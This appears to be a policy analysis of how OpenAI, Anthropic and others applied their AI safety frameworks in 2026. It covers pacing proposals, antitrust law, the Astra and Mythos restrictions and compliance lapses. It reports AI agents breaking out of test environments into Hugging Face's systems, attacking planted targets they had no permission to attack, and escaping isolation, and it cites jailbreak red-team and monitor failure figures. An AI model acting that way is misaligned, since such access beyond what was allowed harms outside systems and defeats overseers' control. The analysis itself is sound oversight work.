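The example also leaves out money. If each company can win enough customers by continuing while the other pauses, each will want to continue whatever the other does, even though both would prefer a joint pause to a race. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the comparison. Karnofsky had rejected the comparison in February because he thought some companies not far behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity. If those companies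 would also prefer a race to a joint pause, they would not voluntarily agree to pause.

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguard requirements for a type of risk if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

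These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's old escape clause, which applied when a competitor was merely on track to pass a threshold. The public announcement is especially useful because outsiders would learn that OpenAI had loosened its rules and why.

The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the competitor offers less protection if the competitor is very careless. If safeguards could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI had 80 while its competitor had 20, OpenAI could drop to 21 and still meet the requirement. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. The condition is also easiest to meet when risk is already high, since a second poorly protected model adds little risk if attackers can already use the first.

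OpenAI starts with strong requirements and may lower them if a competitor behaves badly. Anthropic used to do the same, but Williams and Freund explain that it now starts with weaker requirements and will add stronger protections only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. OpenAI's arrangement is better for accountability because the company has to justify each reduction. Anthropic may never add the stronger protections, and it would not have to explain any single decision.

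### Proposals for shared limits

If the problem with a pause is that it puts one company at a disadvantage, the natural solution is for several to slow down together. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would spend the coming months meeting governments, researchers and competitors to work out whether this was practical, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner", as quoted in Lawfare.

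The break-in at Hugging Face brought OpenAI closer to this view. Axios reported in July that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the company might have to pace development to give society time to strengthen its defences. Some of OpenAI's researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier".

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that each company let outside evaluators work inside it. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about misalignment from them. Current models are much more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. The argument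 is stronger because it explains how researchers would use the time.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company SpaceX, both responded favourably. Karpf questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. A slowdown that keeps everyone in their current position suits the leader, which is a good reason for someone else to set the limits, though it doesn't make slowing down a bad idea.

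On 30 November, both companies published more detailed proposals. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their reasoning that an AI vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it were perfectly aligned. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each new threshold. This closely resembles the promise Anthropic had dropped, except that all the leading developers would make it together.

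Shared limits require a shared measure of ability. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

Perplexity = e raised to the power of −(average of ln p)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If that probability is always one in ten, the perplexity is 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A better predictor has a lower perplexity.

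Perplexity is easy to measure and gives a precise number, if companies use the same text and adjust for differences in how their models split it into tokens. But it mostly reflects what a model has learned from reading. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss some of the most dangerous improvements. OpenAI proposes combining it with other tests. Developers would first have to show that people can monitor their models well enough, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company has not specified the threshold or how a developer would pass.

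Amodei's November essay outlines a possible law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators inside companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve AI and provide a way to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. He still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

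The proposed speed limit would require a company to wait after training a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposes a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The waiting period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

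Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it absurdly inadequate to wait 14 days before using a new model for research on making models more capable. The real delay may be even shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If each new model makes research twice as fast as the last, 14 days of work with the old model would take seven with the new one, so the company loses only seven days. Over six generations of models, the number Häggström uses for illustration, that comes to 42 days. A 90-day wait would delay research by 45 days per generation, or about nine months in total. Even the 14-day wait has some value, though, because safety researchers can study the new model during that time.

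The waiting period would delay a company's models somewhat without limiting how capable they could become. OpenAI's proposed thresholds would stop a company whose safeguards were not ready, even if it had progressed slowly. Combining the two would be stronger than either alone, because slower progress would give developers more time to prepare the safeguards required at each threshold.

Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic speeds up the field by staying ahead, but thinks the lead helps it move other companies towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this benefit doesn't justify the speedup because even Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

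### Would an agreement be legal?

US competition law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a professional body's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about the law already discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause.

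Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

The subscribers may struggle to show that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough, and that a complaint must include facts suggesting that they agreed to it. Several executives who praise the same idea could simply share an opinion. A company that publicly offers to pause if its competitors do takes a greater legal risk, because a court might treat the offer and a competitor's matching promise as a deal. Yet the two-company example suggests that conditional promises like this are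 the most likely to reduce the danger.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is probably right about much of this work, since a company can publish its test results or improve its own safeguards without an agreement with competitors. Limits on the pace of development are harder to arrange without legal protection. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the question for *AI & Antitrust* in November, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

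Legislation would avoid most of the difficulty. Companies that each obey a waiting period required by law have not made an agreement with one another, and the law would also apply to companies that don't want to slow down.

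## Have frameworks delayed or restricted any models?

A company may hold back a model for reasons other than its framework. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public for most of the spring of 2026, although its policy did not require it to. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra that August, and its framework explains part of that decision.

### What would count as evidence

Four things together would make a good case that a framework constrained a decision:

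- The company named a threshold in advance.
- It found that a model had reached the threshold, or might have.
- It changed its plans in a way that cost it something.
- There is reason to think it would have acted differently without the framework.

The last is the hardest to establish, because nobody can watch the same company face the same events without its framework. It also matters most, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that OpenAI's framework affects its decisions and that it does not. Evidence should change those odds as follows:

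New odds = old odds × (chance of the action if the framework matters ÷ chance of the action if it does not)

A dramatic pause can be weaker evidence that a framework matters than a new monitoring rule. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably have paused some training whatever its framework required. An observer who is 50% confident that the framework matters might put the chance of a pause at 95% if it does and 80% if it does not. Seeing the pause then multiplies the odds by about 1.2 and raises the observer's confidence to only 54%. For a monitoring rule that the break-in gave OpenAI little reason to adopt, the chances might be 80% and 20%. Seeing that rule adopted would multiply the odds by four and raise the observer's confidence from 50% to 80%.

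### How OpenAI slowed Astra

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19–20 July | Connected its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in and stopped its most capable models from running code in research systems |
| After the break-in (exact dates unpublished) | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, including some training of Astra |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, and paused work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules |
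| 18 August | Published an account of the pause, with its largest planned run of reinforcement learning still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity |
| 3 September | Released Astra to a limited set of organisations |

After a few days of testing, OpenAI reached its first finding on the night of 6 August and published it the next day. Although it had not yet shown that Astra was Critical, OpenAI required isolated test environments for higher-risk work, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of its weights. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, and said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

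The pause was partial throughout. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Fortune reporter Emily Forlini (2026) writes that smaller training runs, other research and product work all continued, but that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns. On 18 August, OpenAI still had to move a significant number of Astra workloads to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment research first.

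The large training run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back delayed Astra's successors more than Astra itself. OpenAI has not said when the hold began. The hold lasted at least ten days, from the announcement on 18 August to the restart, and nearly six weeks if it began when OpenAI discovered the break-in. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold after OpenAI restarted the large one.

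By 1 September, OpenAI had much more evidence about what Astra could do. The table shows some of the results in OpenAI's system card.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware (226 challenges, run by Irregular) | 86 solved | 34 solved |
| Long attack scenarios (10 challenges, run by Irregular) | 9 solved at least once | 6 solved at least once |
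| Breaking software like that used to contain models (22 challenges) | 10 solved | 1 solved |
| Working out how programs function without their source code (262 challenges, four tries each) | 99.2% | 68.7% |

Astra also scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known browser flaws, but OpenAI warned that this score might be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different published flaw from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

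The most important evidence came from the trials in which OpenAI's experts watched Astra work without guiding it. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so they asked Astra to try the official version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account in no more than 12 hours.

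Before the release, OpenAI also checked whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the July break-in. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target that the models had no permission to attack in the surrounding test software. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after the planted target in more than half of the runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that the test covered only two planted services and cannot show how Astra would behave everywhere.

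At launch, OpenAI restricted access to Astra's hacking abilities much more than access to the model as a whole. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that paying users would get the model "in the coming days", and subscribers on the $20-a-month plan began to receive it within days (Jordan News, *Astra Arrives on ChatGPT Plus*). Only a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, could use its full cybersecurity abilities (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders.

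The restriction made a large difference. With its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of an exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. Sol, the weaker model that Astra replaced, completed 5% with standard safeguards, so ordinary customers got slightly less of this help from Astra than from Sol.

### What the framework required and what the break-in prompted

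OpenAI has explained the slowdown in different ways. On 18 August it cited both the break-in and the finding about Astra, and told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) still called the break-in the trigger. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that the two-week pause had followed the incident. A spokesperson told Forlini and other reporters that "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that OpenAI then took extra time to make sure the launch was safe.

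The September account is more specific and fits the dates better. If the two-week pause began when OpenAI discovered the break-in, it would have ended around 3 August, before the finding about Astra. At the Black Hat security conference that week, an OpenAI engineer was already saying that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The framework also had no rule that would have stopped OpenAI from training a model rated High, such as Sol.

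| Measure | Main trigger | Did the framework require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | The break-in | No |
| Isolation and monitoring for tool-using tests and training on models at least as capable as Sol | The break-in | Not in this form |
| Pause on Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | The finding about Astra | Yes in substance, once the model was Critical; OpenAI acted earlier |
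| Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, including in everyday work | The finding about Astra | Yes in substance; the framework requires safeguards during development but does not name this one |
| Hold on the largest training run | Both | Unclear |
| Limited access to Astra's hacking ability | The Critical rating | It required adequate safeguards, and OpenAI chose this one |

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt work on a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but this rule never stopped all work on Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI had found only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it allowed Astra work that met the new security rules to continue. By 1 September, when OpenAI rated the model Critical, it had decided what safeguards such a model needed and had restarted the large run. Axios and Forlini, however, both described the slowdown as required by the framework.

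OpenAI therefore set the standard in the same weeks it was trying to meet it. If it had specified the safeguards in 2025, people could have compared its conduct in August with a standard set before it had a product waiting for release.

The framework still seems to have made a difference. The measures OpenAI took after the break-in already covered training and tests. On 7 August, it extended monitoring to everything Astra did with tools and applied its strictest security to all Astra workloads. It also required Astra models to pass a new safety evaluation before staff could use them as coding agents, and restricted that use at first. These steps followed a finding about a threshold that OpenAI had published in advance, and some of them applied only to Astra. OpenAI might have taken them anyway, since the break-in had made everyone there more cautious. I estimate that the framework accounts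 for much of the extra protection around Astra but little of the two-week pause.

### Mythos and the policy that did not apply

Anthropic restricted a model for longer than OpenAI did, though its policy did not require the restriction. Anthropic staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, the first the company had held before an internal launch. In tests, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available, and gave access to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. The public got a safer version in June, eight to twelve weeks after the announcement. An Anthropic product manager told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative"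 with that release.

Anthropic writes in a footnote to the model's *System Card* (2026) that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy had no threshold for hacking, and Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from the dangers the policy did cover remained low. It thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would have stayed low even with a general release.

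The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of how the more capable model changed its latest risk report, and to keep up its level 3 protections. Neither duty would have kept the model from the public. Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which the footnote does not mention, does cover cyberattacks and may have influenced the decision to withhold the model.

Commenters on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* disagreed about the footnote. Some thought the policy had failed to control the release, while others thought Anthropic had responded to a specific danger that the policy was not meant to address. These views can both be true, because Anthropic acted carefully but its main safety policy had no rule for the most urgent danger its model posed. If OpenAI had built the same model, its framework would have required the company to decide whether the model was High or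 Critical in cybersecurity.

Companies can also hold back a model without a framework. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Mythos* that Mythos was the first model since GPT-2 to be initially withheld from the public. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, four years before the first framework, out of a general worry about misuse. Mythos is therefore good evidence that a company will give up a general release for safety, but almost no evidence that a framework will make it do so.

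### Earlier cases

When companies first applied stronger safeguards, this changed the terms of model releases more than their dates. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its level 3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. This case meets the first three conditions well, since Anthropic had already published the threshold and the safeguards took considerable effort to build. Anthropic also said that the policy worked as a forcing function, which is some evidence on the remaining condition, although it comes from the company itself.

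In June 2025, as its models approached its own High threshold for biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. That July, ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks online, became the first release it treated as High in biology. In February 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, became the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI extended the cybersecurity safeguards to the general-purpose GPT-5.4 in March, according to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*.

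Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks, but not the Critical level. It responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. An early warning is supposed to prompt this kind of response, but reaching the alert threshold did not require Google to hold the model back.

| Case | Trigger | Action | Length of delay | Cost | Did the framework require it? |
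|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out the weapons threshold | Level 3 safeguards at release | Not stated | Classifiers and security; no figure | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Alert threshold for cyberattacks | More testing and faster work on safeguards | None stated | No figure | A response, but no restriction |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI treated it as High in biology | Safeguards against biological misuse | Not stated | No figure | Yes |
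| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity | Safeguards against misuse for hacking | Not stated | No figure | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April–June 2026 | Hacking ability | Access for selected partners only | 8 to 12 weeks | Sales from a general release; no figure | No |
| OpenAI's training pause, summer 2026 | The Hugging Face break-in | Pause in some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | "Great cost and delays", by OpenAI's account | No |
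| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Possible, then confirmed, Critical hacking ability | Paused workloads, more monitoring, limited access | Some weeks, shared with the training pause | Extra computing power and restricted sales; no total | Largely |

In most cases where the framework clearly applied, the company added safeguards and still released the product. The longest restriction was unrelated to the policy's requirements. A framework can be useful even if it never delays anything, because a company that prepares early should have its safeguards ready in time. But this record cannot show what a company would do if its safeguards were not ready and a rival was about to launch.

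### Other reasons to slow down

A company may gain from announcing that its model is dangerous. OpenAI gave the news about Astra to Axios first, and customers can also take a Critical rating in hacking as a sign that the model is extremely good at finding flaws. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that not everyone thought the industry's warnings should be taken at face value.

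Publicity cannot be the whole explanation, however. OpenAI could have advertised Astra's abilities without pausing work or refusing requests from paying customers, and it warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Alarming statements can also put investors off. Axios, citing The Information, reported that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive to talk less about catastrophe.

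Selective access could be an ordinary commercial rollout. Companies often give important customers a new product first, and a business that sells to defenders has good reason to start with those who protect critical infrastructure. This explains the first few days of Astra's release fairly well, since most customers were only waiting their turn. It is a weaker explanation for the limits on exploit-writing, which stayed in place for ordinary users, and for Mythos, which Anthropic kept from most potential customers for at least eight weeks.

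Government pressure is harder to separate from the company's own judgement. The Trump administration was developing a process for reviewing models before release and had briefed some companies on it in the week of the Astra announcement. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay, which suggests that nobody ordered it. But a company that expects regulation has a reason to look careful beforehand, and members of Congress were also calling for new measures after the break-ins, according to *OpenAI tightens controls*, an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu.

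OpenAI may also have paused to keep its staff. Several senior safety or ethics staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. He still considered the effort legitimate, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Anthropic offers a rough comparison. It had also discovered that its models had broken into outside systems, but on 14 August it said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In February it had dropped its promise to pause, while OpenAI still had a rule about halting. The contrast is what one would expect if frameworks matter, but it involves only two companies, and OpenAI's incident was more serious because its models had to break out of their test environment.

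The evidence of real costs is better than the evidence about motives, but it is incomplete. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes the cost of delayed research, engineering work and continuing monitoring.

The delay could have cost much more. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI. If 100,000 of them had stood idle for two weeks, at an assumed price of $2 an hour each, the loss would have been:

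100,000 × 24 × 14 × $2 ≈ $67 million

The true figure was probably lower, because OpenAI could use chips from a paused run for other work. Lost time may have mattered more than lost computing power, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public and competing closely for customers. Outsiders cannot measure the lost time exactly either, because OpenAI never published Astra's original planned release date.

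A delay of a few weeks is short by the standards of most safety work. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that the length matters less than whether a company gives itself enough time to meet a reasonable standard. By that measure, OpenAI's delay had mixed results. The company used the time to strengthen its isolation and monitoring, but its strongest models could still escape from the isolated systems in October, well after the large run had restarted.

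## Where have companies fallen short of their own frameworks?

Most of what a framework requires is more routine than holding back a model, such as running tests on time, publishing the results and keeping safeguards working. Companies have fallen short by breaking their own rules, interpreting vague rules in their own favor, and changing rules shortly before they would have applied. Breaking a rule is not always the most dangerous of these, since one documented breach was a three-day delay.

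### Anthropic's list of lapses

In October 2024, a year after publishing its policy, Anthropic described its first review of its own compliance in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. It listed four lapses on its policy page.

| What Anthropic was supposed to do | What it did | What it changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Test at least every three months | Finished a round of tests three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
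| Use specified placeholder tasks to test autonomy | Used different tasks without updating the policy, which arguably required an update | Removed the ambiguity |
| Draw out the model's full ability | Left basic elicitation techniques out of some tests | Began to track such gaps systematically |
| Design tests with a sixfold safety margin | Relied on observation and rough predictions in one area | Acknowledged the problem in the new policy |

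Anthropic concluded that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. The first two were procedural. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as in the earlier example, three days would add about 2%, which is trivial compared with a sixfold margin. Anthropic also thought the new autonomy tasks were better than the old ones.

The other two lapses could have affected safety. One missing technique was best-of-N, in which testers let a model try a task several times and keep the best result. Without it, a test can underestimate a model's abilities. A safety margin is supposed to allow for such errors, but Anthropic had not designed its tests in one area to include one. The models of 2024 were probably too weak for this to matter.

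Anthropic responded to its late tests by testing every six months instead of every three. It wanted to avoid rushed tests, which is a good reason, but the change had a larger effect than the lateness. At the same growth rate, a sixfold margin between the alarm and the danger point lasts about nine months, so the minimum warning fell from about six months to three.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The gap was more serious than anything on the 2024 list, because the company had less protection against dangerous requests than it believed. That weakened safety whether or not it violated the policy's wording.

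### Late and missing documents

xAI's delay in replacing its draft framework was more than a missed deadline, because it left the Grok models already on sale without a framework for months. Mistral and Zhipu missed the Seoul deadline altogether.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company's explanation was that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. They add that other companies had released models and published the safety reports months later or not at all. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, objected that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish tests of powerful models.

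OpenAI's explanation may be sound, since a model weaker than those already on sale adds little danger. But OpenAI decides which models are frontier models, and without a report outsiders have less evidence to check that decision. A missing report is a procedural failing if the company has done the tests and acted on the results, but it becomes a safety problem if the tests contain a mistake that an outside reader would have caught.

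These examples are weak evidence of which companies behave best, because violations are easier to find when a company publishes specific rules and detailed results than when it publishes neither. Critics would struggle to show, for example, that a release violated xAI's risk tiers, because the tiers are undefined.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity and the first test of its rule that such models need safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place, and argued that the company had therefore also broken California's SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

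OpenAI denied both claims. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company called the wording of its rule "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a High cybersecurity rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human direction. It saw no evidence that the model had this ability, and its Safety Advisory Group agreed.

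The critics' reading fits the text better. OpenAI's framework uses the words "in conjunction with" in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. If OpenAI did find them ambiguous, it could have settled the meaning before the release, as the Midas Project pointed out. Instead, it did so in the system card for the model that benefited.

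OpenAI's evidence about autonomy was also weak. The company had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. Elsewhere in the system card, it described results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.

OpenAI applied two different standards of proof to GPT-5.3-Codex. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability, but for autonomy it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to require safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the rule.

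This dispute concerned safety as well as procedure. OpenAI had monitored its staff's use of Codex models for five months, and the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to misbehave. But the monitoring happened after the model had acted, so it could not prevent harm. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use.

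OpenAI promised to clarify the rule in a later version of the framework. By August, its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI was still preparing the new version that month, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, argued that those models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI can partly answer this, because the rule covers large-scale internal use and the break-in happened during a test. But if OpenAI had built stronger monitoring for internal use in February, it might have been ready to extend to testing by July.

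### Had the Hugging Face models reached Critical?

The break-in led to a second complaint. Several experts, including Calvin and Johnston, thought the models had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

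Part of OpenAI's definition covers a model that can exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Johnston accepted that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not be severe enough to meet it, since it could require a flaw that gives deep control of an operating system.

The incident seems closer to the alternative, a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal, because the agents were told to solve a test and worked out the route to Hugging Face themselves. But OpenAI does not define "hardened" or say how new the attack has to be.

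OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold and said it would publish a technical report after its review. On 7 August, OpenAI said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical, and that Astra had not taken part in the break-in. In that announcement, it gave no rating for the unreleased research model, which had done most of the damage.

OpenAI should have explained whether it thought that model reached the Critical threshold. A Critical rating would have triggered its promise to halt development, but OpenAI let work resume one workload at a time. The company may have had good grounds for a lower rating, but its announcement did not make clear whether it had assessed the model against the threshold and found it fell short, or had not done the assessment at all.

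OpenAI also faces allegations about how it ran its tests. In a letter to the company in August, state attorneys general (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026) quoted press reports of "multiple red flags" before the break-in. Monitoring systems had reportedly been disconnected in some earlier tests. Four people familiar with OpenAI's training told reporters that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with data from several fast-moving tests at once. These accounts are second-hand, but if accurate, they describe a failure that directly affected safety, however one interprets the framework.

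### When is a risk "sufficiently minimized"?

OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized because it could apply to any level of dangerous ability. GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much room for interpretation the standard leaves, because OpenAI published detailed evidence about the model's safeguards against hacking.

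Much of that evidence was unfavourable:

- Hired testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across many different harmful requests. They found six that worked fully and 14 that worked partly.
- Other testers spent 2,151 hours looking for dangerous content that the main monitoring model failed to block. Experts confirmed 132 cases.
- On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitoring model caught 77.8% of dangerous requests and 88.8% of dangerous answers.
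- The UK's AISI developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries at each request, it worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden requests.

OpenAI decided that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk, arguing that jailbreaks were hard to find, that it could still detect and ban people who used them, and that it could quickly fix any that became public. The hired testers had attacked only one layer of the safeguards, using earlier models. An attacker who needs 200 tries also gives OpenAI many chances to detect the attempts.

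A different committee could have used the same evidence to refuse the release. The hired testers needed about 229 hours for each full jailbreak, but AISI needed ten, and a state or a well-funded criminal group may have people as skilled as AISI's. OpenAI acknowledged that banned users might return under new identities and that false alarms could delay the discovery of real attackers. On the difficult examples, about three-quarters of the answers the monitoring model flagged were not dangerous enough to block.

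OpenAI applied the same phrase to safeguards that a government team had broken in ten hours and, seven months later, to Astra's biological safeguards, in which four companies had found no severe jailbreak. Both decisions would comply with the framework. A rule could instead state how long a skilled team must try and fail to break the safeguards before a release. Someone would still have to judge who counts as skilled, but a weak result would be harder to accept.

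*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines how strongly each provision of the framework binds OpenAI, distinguishing actions that a policy allows, encourages, requests or demands. It finds that the framework requests tests for a small minority of known AI risks and demands none.

Coggins and colleagues reserve the word "demands" for requirements that nobody can work around, and note that the framework is only a PDF file. Hardly any written policy could meet that standard. Their more useful point is that the chief executive can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, so a release against that advice would not necessarily break the framework.

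### Rules changed before they applied

Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment before any model had triggered it, and Meta and xAI loosened some of their conditions in 2026. Two smaller edits from spring 2025 raise the same problem.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote about which attackers its level 3 security standard had to stop. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for or under pressure from a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Days later, Anthropic activated the standard for Claude Opus 4.

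Anthropic called this a "minor revision" in an announcement that gave no reason and referred readers to the policy's change log. There is a reasonable case for the new wording. Employees need access to do their work, so a skilled one is much harder to stop than an outsider, and a company should not claim protection it cannot provide. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 also included a programme to detect insider threats and a requirement for more than one person to authorise access to model weights, so the edit did not mean it had no defences against its own staff.

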